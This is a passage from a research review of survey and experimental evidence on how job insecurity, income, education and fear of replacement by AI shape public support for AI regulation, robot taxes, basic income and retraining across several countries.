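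The regression may also partly reflect who has an opinion. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity wanted regulation less than those who saw it as an opportunity. Well-off and educated people may be more likely to have thought about AI, and so less likely to choose the middle of the scale.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an "elite" of 1,632 people, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Both gaps are more than seven times their standard errors. The average preference for government is 2.9 points, so people outside the elite must have little preference either way.

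The safety gap may reflect differences between countries more than class. High earners make up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but 13% of the German, British and American samples. The elite group therefore probably includes many Indian and Chinese respondents, who have the weakest preference for safety among the seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention adjusting for this. Country mix is less likely to explain the elite's stronger preference for government, because Indian respondents barely have that preference.

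The questionnaire contained a better measure of economic security than any of these. It asked respondents how satisfied they were with their country's economy and with their own household's finances, but Lundgren and Tallberg report no analysis of either answer. The answer about household finances would be more useful, because a person on a good salary may still struggle with debt or rent. Anyone with the data could check whether such people want more AI regulation than others do, or prefer a different regulator.

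### More regulators to choose from

The choice between government and technology firms leaves out regulators that many people might prefer to both. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* reports preliminary results from a larger choice experiment, run between June and August 2024 with 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between proposed international agreements that differed in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, what the agreement covered and how countries would enforce it.

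People's strongest preference was for agreements with many members. They also favoured the United Nations as the leader over the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together, and generally favoured agreements with some enforcement over those with none. The preference for enforcement suggests less support for purely voluntary commitments like those companies made in Seoul, although no proposal put companies in charge.

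Gallego and colleagues also asked people which dangers of AI concerned them most, and the most common answers were weapons and job losses. In the choices, however, people preferred agreements on protecting personal data. The researchers suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy. If so, people can be very worried about losing work to AI without seeing an AI treaty as the answer, which would fit the theory that insecure workers want compensation.

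Shared control also has support among Americans. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for the research organisation RAND. They asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked an arrangement chose one of the two partnerships.

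In this survey, income did predict whom people chose. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more had 2.9 times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above", and 2.2 times the odds of choosing a multinational one, compared with people whose household incomes were under $25,000. Income did not significantly predict choosing the US government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, so part of the income effect may again be that richer people are more likely to have an opinion. Also, their question is about who should run AI, and a person could want companies to run it under strict government rules.

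### Bans

None of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals was a ban. The closest substitute for an experiment that includes one is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI safety rules. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies in fixed pairs. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

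In the poll, support for a ban also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre without AI-specific rules, 57% wanted a ban, but only 38% did when the data centre would have mandatory safeguards, and 47% preferred the safeguards. As in the worked example, people who distrust the government may put little faith in the safeguards and prefer the ban. The AI Policy Institute breaks its results down by party, age and gender, but not by trust, so its results can't be used to test this.

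The poll also found a much larger preference for government-led regulation than the choice experiment did. Voters chose government-led standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%, while the corresponding split among Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment was about 52.5% to 47.5%. An advocacy group's wording may have contributed to the difference, since the pollsters described the standards as measures against bioweapons and loss of human control. The poll's comparison was also simpler. People who compare only regulators tend to prefer the government, but when the purpose of the rules also varies, most seem to choose based on the purpose.

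*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a different kind of experiment. A sample of 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India saw five pairs of algorithms in 2019 and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied at random in seven features, including the risk to jobs, the number of new jobs and how they treated personal data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people chose to prohibit an algorithm.

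| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Passes on personal data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The Indian figure in the first row is for a "somewhat high" risk. The effects of discrimination in China and India and of privacy in Chile could be due to chance. The effects of new jobs in India and of privacy in China are borderline statistically significant.

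In all five countries, people were more willing to prohibit an algorithm if it threatened the jobs of people like them. Because the algorithm's features varied at random, this effect can't be explained by job-destroying algorithms also seeming unfair or intrusive. It is good evidence that people see prohibition as a way to protect work. But the prospect of new jobs reduced support for prohibition by about as much, even though those jobs would go to society as a whole, not specifically to people like them.

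Moral objections varied more between countries, and in Germany and Britain they could outweigh the economic ones. Ehret combined the estimates to predict how people would react to algorithms with several features at once. Germans were less likely than average to prohibit an algorithm that was fair, easy to understand and respectful of privacy but brought a high risk of unemployment and no new jobs. People in the other four countries were about as likely as average to prohibit it. An algorithm that discriminated and shared data without consent, but created jobs and threatened none, was more likely than average to be prohibited in Germany and, less certainly, in Britain.

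The experiment does not measure how many people want bans, because respondents had to prohibit one of the two algorithms each time. Even someone who opposes all bans is recorded as choosing five. Ehret also asked people how much they approved of each algorithm, without forcing a choice, and found much the same pattern. But the experiment did not offer conditions on an algorithm's use or benefits for people who lose their jobs, and people might prefer either to a ban. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample was mostly male, urban and educated.

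Ehret found that reactions to the economic features did not depend on the skills that respondents' occupations require. This resembles Lundgren and Tallberg's result for occupation, but Ehret's experiment told people that the algorithm threatened workers like them. It could therefore show how people react once they believe their job is at risk, but not who would believe this without being told.

### An experiment in the EU and the United States

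In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias studied 1,375 people in the EU and the United States, including policymakers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. Sixty-five interviews with AI experts and government officials informed the design of an experiment with the other 1,310 people. Each participant in the experiment read about one randomly assigned risk (disinformation, job losses or the safety of children online) and then answered questions about regulation. Although the study concerns different types of regulation, participants did not choose between proposals.

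Reading about disinformation or risks to children affected attitudes to regulation more among conservatives than among liberals, who already supported it more. Abendroth-Dias reports no such effect for job losses. The threat to jobs may therefore be a weaker argument for AI rules than the threat to children, at least among conservatives, but the conference abstract gives no effect sizes. Because every group read about some risk, the experiment can compare the three risks but cannot show whether reading about any of them raised support.

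Political affiliation predicted support for AI regulation in this study, but ideology did not in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's duty to provide for people, and party can predict support even when those views don't.

Americans were also more satisfied than EU respondents with their government's regulation of technology, although the EU has regulated it far more. Satisfaction seems to depend on what people expected of their government, so it is a poor measure of how much regulation they want.

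## Surveys of income, job insecurity and fear of replacement by AI

When Ehret told people that an algorithm threatened workers like them, they became more willing to prohibit it. In surveys, workers who already believe that their own job is threatened in this way are more likely than other workers to want taxes on robots and a basic income. The large surveys have included few questions about whether these workers also want AI regulated.

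The best evidence comes from *Risks that Matter*, an OECD survey. Its latest wave, in November and December 2024, covered more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State* (Chueri, 2026) analyses their answers.

### Who expects AI to take their job

Respondents judged how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. Chueri counts people as fearing replacement if they answered "likely" or "very likely", and leaves out those who could not choose. Strictly, this measures expectation rather than fear, since a worker who plans to retire in three years might think replacement likely and not mind.

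About 35% of people expected to be replaced, and the share was nearly the same among those with low, medium and high education. It differed much more between countries, from about 20% in Estonia and Austria to more than 50% in Turkey and South Korea.

Earlier automation mostly threatened people with less education, so the even spread is new. Thomas's *Socio‑economic risks in a changing world*, the OECD's own account of the survey, finds a similarly even spread in the worry that someone on an internet platform will do the job instead. This worried 34% of highly educated workers and 33% of the rest. In the 2022 wave, the share worried about replacement was five percentage points higher among highly educated workers than among workers with little education. Most industries also had similar levels of worry, with between 30% and 40% of workers in 11 of 19 industries thinking a robot would probably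 replace them. Exceptions included mining (53%), public administration (19%) and health and social work (17%).

Fear of AI is almost unrelated to education, so researchers can separate their effects fairly easily, which is much harder to do with income and education.

The measure has two weaknesses. According to Thomas, the OECD asked the question only of people in paid work or temporarily away from it, which leaves out the unemployed, who have the least economic security. The same workers also gave similar answers about other threats. About a third expected to lose their job to someone on a platform, and 28% expected it to move abroad. If these are largely the same people, "fear of AI" may partly be a general feeling that one's job is unsafe. Chueri does not control for the other fears.

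### What people who fear replacement support

Frey gives the wording of the policy question in *Demanding social protection for growth and economic security*, another chapter of the OECD's report. Respondents said how far they supported twelve things the government could do about digitalisation and technological change, bearing in mind the cost and how they and their family might benefit. Chueri analyses four of the twelve. The figures below are predicted shares, with education, income, job contract, sex and age held constant.

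| Policy | Support among those who expect replacement by AI | Support among those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Higher or more accessible unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half, slightly lower |
| Retraining | About 53% | More than 60% |

The gap for the robot tax corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, and the gap for basic income to about 1.2. People who fear being replaced by AI are less keen than others on retraining, the remedy governments offer most readily. Chueri's explanation is that training helps only in the long run, while the threat is immediate. Workers who expect to lose their current job to AI may also doubt that their next one would be safe.

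The retraining result makes the others more believable, because a habit of agreeing would have raised the fearful group's support for retraining as well.

The differences between the two groups are a better guide than the levels of support. Frey reports that 74% of all respondents supported retraining, far more than Chueri predicts for either group. Chueri's predictions are for one typical person, and the choice of that person affects the level, but the gap between them and Frey's figure is still surprisingly large.

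The robot tax item also covers taxes on technology companies. Respondents rated "a tax on robots and/or technology companies", so the 60% includes people who want large technology companies to pay more tax and have no view on robots. Other items on the list are closer to job protection, such as subsidies to firms in the hardest-hit industries to prevent job losses, priority for national workers in hiring, and tariffs. Chueri does not analyse these items, which would help show whether fearful workers want to keep their jobs or want somebody else to pay for the damage.

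Part of this pattern predates ChatGPT. Using an earlier wave of the same survey, in 24 countries, Busemeyer et al. found that people who feared losing their job to technology were more supportive of both unemployment benefits and a robot tax. People with degrees, high incomes and constant contact with technology at work generally preferred training, but those among them who felt at risk also leaned towards compensation and protection. The link between fear and support for unemployment benefits is much weaker in Chueri's data. Attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from asking about AI instead of technology in general.

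*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews older research and finds that only a handful of studies link exposure to technological risk with support for training, while most link it with support for benefits or redistribution. It finds no clear difference between studies that measured people's fears and studies that measured how automatable their occupations are. An Australian survey of 1,035 people by Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner is an exception. People worried about displacement backed education and training, as well as a basic income and taxes on technology companies. They did not back limits on working hours, one way of sharing out scarce work.

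### Where the welfare state is already generous

Chueri also tests whether fear has the same effect everywhere, by adding public social spending (as a share of the economy) to the equation, together with its product with fear:

ln(odds of support) = a + b₁ × fear + b₂ × spending + b₃ × (fear × spending) + …

The effect of fear in a given country is then b₁ + b₃ × spending. If b₃ is negative, fear has less effect where spending is higher. For example, with invented values of 0.6 for b₁ and −0.02 for b₃ per percentage point of spending, the effect is 0.3 in a country that spends 15% of its GDP on social protection, which is an odds ratio of 1.35. If half of the unafraid there want higher unemployment benefits, 57% of the fearful do. In a country that spends 30%, the effect is zero and the two groups are equally likely to want higher benefits.

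Chueri finds this pattern for unemployment benefits and basic income, and a weaker version for retraining. In high-spending countries, people who fear replacement are less likely to want benefits expanded than similar people in low-spending countries. Support for the robot tax among people who fear replacement is about the same whatever their country spends.

The simplest explanation is that the question is whether government should do more, and people who already have good benefits need less added to them. Frey reports that 53% of Danes and 90% of Chileans want their government to do more for their economic security, but this is hardly evidence that Danes care less about security. On this reading, generous benefits satisfy part of the demand for income support, including a basic income, which none of these countries has. They do not satisfy the demand for a robot tax, which counts against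 the prediction that good benefits make people relaxed about automation itself, at least among those who expect to lose their job to it.

The evidence for the interaction rests on only 27 levels of spending, one for each country, though Chueri's calculation accounts for this by allowing the effect of fear to differ between countries for other reasons too. Total social spending is also a crude measure of what a dismissed worker would receive. Much of it goes to pensions and healthcare, so a country with many pensioners can spend a lot while paying the unemployed little. Chueri recommends that later studies look at specific institutions instead.

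### Why benefits might not be enough

A robot tax could appeal to fearful workers more than benefits do because a job provides things that benefits cannot replace. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tested whether income can replace a job by asking 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what share of their salary, paid as a guaranteed income, would persuade them to leave their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120% of it. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

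This fifth is spread across income groups rather than concentrated among well-paid professionals with interesting jobs. It includes 21% of low earners, 18% of middle earners and 22% of high earners. Jacobs also sorted workers by what they value most in a job. About a third mainly value the work itself, 26% the pay, 23% the company of others and 17% the status. These proportions are similar across incomes and occupations, so income is a poor predictor of who could be compensated with money.

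However, workers who thought AI was likely to automate their job asked for less money to leave it, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. If they wanted above all to keep their jobs, one would expect them to ask for more. Perhaps a guaranteed income looks better to people who expect to lose their salary anyway, or perhaps pessimists both fear AI and settle for less, a possibility that Jacobs raises. The question also concerned leaving by choice, which may feel quite different from being replaced by a machine.

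Jacobs's findings on politics fit the idea of protection better. When people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the feeling that the political system is rigged rose most among those who valued work for reasons other than pay. Income support might therefore leave some of the anger in place. Jacobs did not ask whether these workers would want AI restricted.

### From robot taxes to AI rules

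The four policies that Chueri analyses are welfare and tax measures. None is a model of AI regulation, because none sets rules on what AI companies may build, test or sell. Frey's full list of twelve policies doesn't cover the safety of AI systems either.

The robot tax comes closest to a restriction, since it makes replacing staff more expensive. Chueri groups it with other scholars' proposals for preserving work, including stricter rules on deploying AI and a ban in certain sectors. Someone who wants a tax to slow automation would plausibly also accept rules that slow it, but this is an inference, and it is weaker for rules that have less to do with jobs. For example, a law requiring companies to test their models for help with bioweapons would not protect an accountant from dismissal.

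People also support the robot tax for reasons unrelated to fear. Those who think many welfare recipients do not deserve their benefits were more supportive of the tax and of retraining, but less supportive of basic income and unemployment benefits. They may see the tax as a way to help workers without paying people who do not work, and this motive gives them no obvious reason to care about AI safety.

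A 2026 British survey covered both regulation and economic measures. According to Euronews (2026), 66% of the public wanted tighter regulation of AI firms, 53% wanted retraining programmes and 53% wanted a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it creates. So regulation is at least as popular as the tax in a country where many people worry about jobs. The published summaries do not show whether the worried people are the ones who want regulation.

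The best available data on support for regulating AI at work come from a special Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in all 27 EU countries, conducted in April and May 2024. The European Commission (2025) highlighted that 84% think AI needs careful management, but few people would reject such a mild statement. A question about five specific rules for digital technology at work, including AI, is more useful. The share who thought each rule important ranged from 72% for limiting automated monitoring of staff to 82% for protecting workers' privacy, and was 74% for banning fully automated decision-making.

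The report breaks the answers down by several characteristics and gives an example of each:

| Rule | More supportive group | Less supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting workers' privacy | Almost never have trouble paying bills: 85% | Have trouble at least from time to time: 78–80% |
| More transparency when technology handles personnel decisions | Left education at 20 or older: 82% | Left at 15 or younger: 60% |
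| More transparency when technology handles personnel decisions | In work: 79% | Not in work: 70% |
| Involving workers in the design and adoption of technology | Know how their employer uses digital technology: 86% | Do not know: 70% |
| Limiting automated monitoring | Employer with more than 250 staff: 83% | Employer with fewer than 10 staff: 71–72% |

People who can easily pay their bills were the most likely to consider each of the five rules important, including the ban. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* similarly found higher support among high earners. Both results are equally hard to explain as a demand for protection.

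People who struggle with their bills are also the most negative about AI at work. Only 34% of those who have trouble paying most of the time felt positive about employers using digital technology to collect and store workers' personal data, compared with 42% to 47% of other people. Yet they attach less importance to rules on workplace technology, possibly because they do not expect rules to help them. Frey reports that, across the OECD, only 37% of people are confident that government benefits would see them through financial trouble, and people who doubt that the state would support them may also doubt that it would enforce rules at work. No survey has yet tested this by combining financial difficulty, trust and support for AI rules.

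Most of the five rules concern how employers treat their staff, not whether they may replace them, so workers who fear for their jobs may not have found a rule that addressed their worry. Respondents were also asked how important the rules would be with no mention of costs or of who would make them, so their answers measure demand for regulation but not which regulator they would choose.

### Income, education and knowledge

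Income and fear of replacement by AI are related to the outcome in quite different ways in Chueri's equations, which include both, although studies often treat low income as a sign of insecurity.

| Policy | Fear of replacement by AI | Higher income | More education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | More support | No clear link | No clear link |
| Basic income | More support | Less support | No clear link |
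| Unemployment benefits | Slightly more support | Less support | Slightly more support |
| Retraining | Less support | More support | More support |

Low income and fear of replacement have similar effects on support for basic income and unemployment benefits, but only fear affects support for a robot tax. A researcher who used income to measure insecurity would therefore conclude that insecurity is unrelated to demand for restricting automation. Chueri concludes that wealthier people tend to favour policies that keep work central. This holds for retraining, but rich and poor support the robot tax about equally. Chueri also controls for the security of people's job contracts, which would be the most direct measure of objective security, but does not discuss what it predicts.

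Support for the robot tax depends little on income, but support for AI rules seems to rise with it. This rise could be due to schooling or knowledge, since richer people tend to have more of both. The Eurobarometer figures suggest that these matter more than money. The gap is 22 points between people with long and short schooling, 16 between workers who know how their employer uses technology and those who do not, and only five to seven between people with and without money trouble.

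Schooling probably explains part of the six-point gap between people with and without money trouble, but not all of it. The examples concern different rules, but if schooling made a 22-point difference to all of them, the share who left school by 15 would have to be about 27 points higher among people with money trouble to produce the whole gap (6 / 22 = 0.27). A difference that large seems unlikely, because early leavers are a fairly small minority in most EU countries.

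A regression is a better test, and the only one so far is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where support for regulation rose with income even after controlling for education and knowledge of AI. But the measure of knowledge only separates people who answered all three quiz questions correctly from everyone else, so richer people in each group may still know more. The remaining income effect could also come from richer people being more confident that rules will be enforced, or more used to giving opinions on policy.

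### Personal and national worries

People may also want rules because they fear for other people's jobs. In *Risks that Matter*, 68% thought AI would raise unemployment in their country, about twice the share who expected to lose their own job to it. The retraining results suggest such concern can influence what people support, since those who do not feel threatened support training more than those who do. Haslberger and colleagues call such preferences "sociotropic", meaning based on what happens to society rather than to oneself.

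If worry about the nation matters more than worry about oneself, job insecurity would be a poor predictor of support for AI regulation even if jobs were the main reason people want it. Someone with a safe job might favour restrictions for the sake of their children or their town. This could be why occupation did not predict demand for regulation in seven countries.

*New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, by Grant, Green and Evans, uses original surveys in Britain and the United States to compare how preferences for regulating AI depend on exposure to it at work, concern about its effects on the national economy and labour market, and concern about democracy. They chose these countries because one has a stronger tradition of state intervention than the other. The conference abstract describes the design but reports no results. Unlike *Risks that Matter*, the surveys measure preferences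 for regulating AI, so they could show whether workers who expect to be replaced want AI itself regulated or only want compensation for its effects on them.

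## Experiments that change what people believe about AI and jobs

Workers who fear replacement by AI are more likely to want robot taxes, but surveys cannot show that the fear is the reason. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, point out that workers who find it hard to adapt may both fear automation and want a larger welfare state, without one causing the other. Jacobs concedes that people's politics could also affect how threatening they find AI.

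An experiment avoids both problems. Researchers give randomly chosen people information that may change what they believe about AI and jobs, then ask everyone about policy. People who find it hard to adapt should be about equally common in the groups with and without the information, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the information. However, the result shows only the effect of one text or video on answers that people usually give a few minutes later.

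Most of these experiments measure support for redistribution or welfare. Fewer measure support for rules on AI, and very few measure anything close to voting.

### Support for rules on AI

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people information about how technology will affect either routine work or white-collar work. They expected this information to raise support for AI regulation, especially among people who did the type of work it described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as expected. Perhaps they found it easier to picture AI doing their job. The study did not assign knowledge at random, though, so something else about these people could explain their response.

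A more vivid demonstration may work better. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment by Gallego and others, in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Both results fit the theory that threatened workers want protection.

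*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found no such effect. In August and September 2022, 2,977 American adults read a short article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its staff. Some read a version that added that machines would take over part of the production. Their support for taxing firms and regulating how they operate was 0.03 standard deviations higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out an effect much above 0.1.

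But everyone in this experiment read about layoffs, so it only tests whether people react more strongly to layoffs caused by machines than to other layoffs. The question about regulation also did not mention technology. Readers of the automation article were 4 percentage points more likely to agree that firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost, compared with 36% agreement among the other participants. People who see automation as ordinary business have little reason to want firms punished for it.

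In Ladreit's data, among people who read the article that gave no cause for the layoffs, those who trusted the government were 0.24 points more supportive of regulating firms, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. The gap between those who thought the government efficient and those who did not was 0.58 points, so perceived competence was again more strongly linked to support than trust was. A third group learned, before reading about the robots, that the World Bank ranks the US government among the most effective in the world. Its average support for every policy was almost the same as the other groups'. Either believing that the government is competent does not cause support for regulation, or a short text is too little to change that belief.

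Using AI can reduce support for regulating it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 British adults of working age to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it, so people who avoid AI might have reacted differently.

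### Political statements and arguments

Battiston and colleagues tested messages that voters might hear in a campaign. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, and others read nothing. The optimistic statement promised to promote AI and automation, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from them, and the balanced one promised both. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

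| Outcome | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on automation and AI | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Cites job losses when giving reasons for or against intervention | – | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition on the subject | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

Someone who wants politicians to intervene could want subsidies for AI companies rather than regulation, so the researchers had people choose any number of policies from a list of nine. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, which covered both stronger regulation of AI and social media and the breakup of monopolies. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 5.6 points, depending on the country and the statement. The optimistic statement raised support about as much as the pessimistic one, so reading about the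 subject at all may have mattered more than the threat to jobs.

Arguments about the cost of rules affect support for regulation more than arguments about protecting workers. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, asked 3,500 people in each of five EU countries about six policies, such as giving unions more say over new technology at work. Some respondents read that the policy could protect threatened workers, some read that it could harm the economy or raise prices, some read both arguments, and the rest read neither. The argument about workers raised support slightly, while the argument about costs lowered it by more. The two effects added up, so people who read both were less supportive than people who read neither.

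Gallego and Kuo ran a similar test for AI regulation between April and August 2024 in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government, across the areas of privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers. Each type of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries, and in most policy areas the cost argument reduced support the most.

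If the argument that someone other than the government could regulate AI changes support for government rules, then some of that support depends on people assuming that nobody else would do it. People whose support depends on this assumption want AI to be regulated but only weakly prefer that the government do it.

### Support for redistribution

Golin and Rauh's experiment provides the clearest evidence that beliefs about one's own job affect support for redistribution. In spring 2022, they asked 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of the workers then saw their answer next to the average estimate that people in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. Some heard that this figure came from economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but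 the stated source made no significant difference.

The information was bad news for some workers and good news for others. Someone who had said 20% and saw 50% received 30 points of bad news. The researchers estimated its effect with this equation:

outcome = a + b × informed + c × own estimate + d × (figure shown − own estimate) + controls

The last difference is set to zero for workers who saw no figure. The main outcome is an index of support for redistribution through taxes on income and robots, unemployment benefits, basic income, and early retirement for workers replaced by robots. The estimate of d is 0.22, so 100 points of bad news raise support by 0.22 standard deviations. (The estimate is 0.34 in the paper's text but 0.22 in its table.) For the worker in the example, the increase is 0.22 × 0.3, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

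Most of the effect came from bad news. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the index than uninformed workers, while good news had no systematic effect. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain. The experiment included no question about AI regulation. The closest measure was workers' preferred tax rate on income from robots, which rose by only about 2 percentage points per 100 points of bad news.

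The experimental effect is also only a quarter of the size of the survey correlation in the same data. The estimate of c is 0.87, so workers who felt certain to lose their job were 0.87 standard deviations more supportive of redistribution than similar workers who saw no risk. Most of this correlation may come from other differences between fearful and confident workers. Workers also may not have fully believed the figure they saw. If they moved their own estimates only a quarter of the way towards it, fear could explain the whole correlation. Asking workers for a second estimate after the information would help to tell these explanations apart.

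In Ladreit's experiment, the effect of the automation article on support for retraining and financial help was 0.002 standard deviations. Golin and Rauh (2023), in a revised version of their paper, suggest that the effect was so small because the article changed what people thought about the economy but not about their own occupation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Baobao Zhang, which Haslberger and colleagues cite, even information about people's own jobs changed their beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences.

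In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people more supportive of government retraining without making them more worried about losing their jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think this is because people saw AI as good for themselves but disruptive for others. They had not planned to test this explanation, and the increase in support came entirely from men. Still, the explanation fits the OECD survey, in which workers who did not expect AI to replace them were the keenest on retraining.

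### Voting and political action

Golin and Rauh found no clear effect on which party people intended to vote for. A hundred points of bad news made workers about 5 points more likely to say they would not vote. Very bad news also led workers to describe their own politics as further left, by 0.2 standard deviations. British ChatGPT users moved to the left as well, but they had just answered questions about social policy, and Haslberger and colleagues suspect that some adjusted their ideology to match those answers.

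Battiston and colleagues explain why parties have mostly avoided the subject. The optimistic statement mainly changed the views of pessimists, and the other two mainly changed the views of optimists, so people's views moved closer together. Two of the three statements also made people less willing to sign a petition. A party that campaigned on AI might therefore moderate opinion without gaining committed supporters. Borwein and others, whom they cite, similarly found that candidates gain less support for promising to protect workers from automation than from offshoring.

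The statements did increase polarisation among some people with less economic security, namely those outside work, education and training, and those in occupations highly exposed to AI. The statements came from an invented politician with no party. A statement from a real party leader could well divide people more, because in Pew's polls Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI changed with the party in power.

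### Why the effects are small

The article Ladreit showed Americans made them more negative about technology's effect on American jobs, but not about its effect on their own. The statements Battiston and colleagues used had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their job. If job insecurity affects support for rules mainly through personal fear, neither experiment tested that effect, because neither changed how much people feared for their own jobs.

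Workers' perceived risk is also a poor predictor of their measured risk. Kuo and Gallego measured each occupation's risk in several ways, and none of the measures clearly predicted support for regulating technology, but workers' own concern about technology predicted it to some extent. Workers in exposed occupations who do not feel exposed have no personal reason to ask for regulation.

Nobody knows the true risk, however, so researchers cannot simply correct people's mistakes. The figures in Golin and Rauh's experiment were other workers' guesses. Across narrow occupations, the correlation between the average guesses in 2020 and 2022 was only 0.35. The low correlation is probably partly noise from small groups, but it suggests that workers have no settled view of which occupations are in danger.

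The effects of a single message also seem to fade. About two months after their experiment, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in support for intervention or for any policy. This smaller sample had about 750 people per group, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly 2.5 points. The original 6.7-point effect would probably still have been visible, but an effect half as large could easily have gone unnoticed. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, which happened in between, may also have changed views in all the groups.

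Repeating a message may not be enough to change people's views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI system argued about basic income. But hearing arguments about a policy for weeks is different from seeing colleagues lose their jobs, which researchers can't ethically arrange.

Support is often already high, which leaves fewer people to persuade. In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect equals nearly a fifth of the remaining 36%. In the German poll, where about 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, persuading the same fraction of the rest would add only about 2 points. High initial support cannot explain all the weak results, though. In Ladreit's control group, between 25% and 35% neither supported nor opposed regulating firms,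 so many people could still have been persuaded.

Inattention makes effects look smaller as well. Battiston and colleagues asked comprehension questions about the statements, and the effects roughly doubled when they kept only people who made fewer than three mistakes. (Those people may also differ in other ways, such as being more interested in politics.)

Policy questions may also be hard to answer, because someone who has just learned that AI threatens jobs still has to work out which law would help and whether the government would enforce it.

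### Newer experiments

Most of this evidence comes from 2022 to 2024, and beliefs may have changed since. Few of the Britons in the 2023 experiment thought it likely that technology would take their job within five years. In the OECD's late 2024 survey, about 35% of workers across 27 countries expected AI to do so. The change in beliefs is probably smaller than this gap, because the OECD survey also asks about many other risks, which may make people more worried.

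Researchers have begun to repeat these tests with information about how AI could affect participants' own jobs. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper scheduled for a conference in April 2026, examines whether correcting people's beliefs about their own automation risk changes their support for public policies. *AI Survey France*, a registered trial, shows workers an infographic about how far AI can replace people in their occupation, based on a classification of about 400 occupations.

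*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a Cornell University trial that received ethics approval in June 2026, has a planned sample of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. A comparison between two groups of that size has the standard 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. Golin and Rauh's estimate for 30 points of bad news was less than a third of that, so the trial would probably fail to detect a real effect that small.

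## Comparisons between welfare-state types

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to welfare states, as they can assign them to watch a video about AI. To find out whether welfare states affect who people want to regulate AI, they have to compare countries, which also differ in many other ways.

### Students in the United Kingdom and Poland

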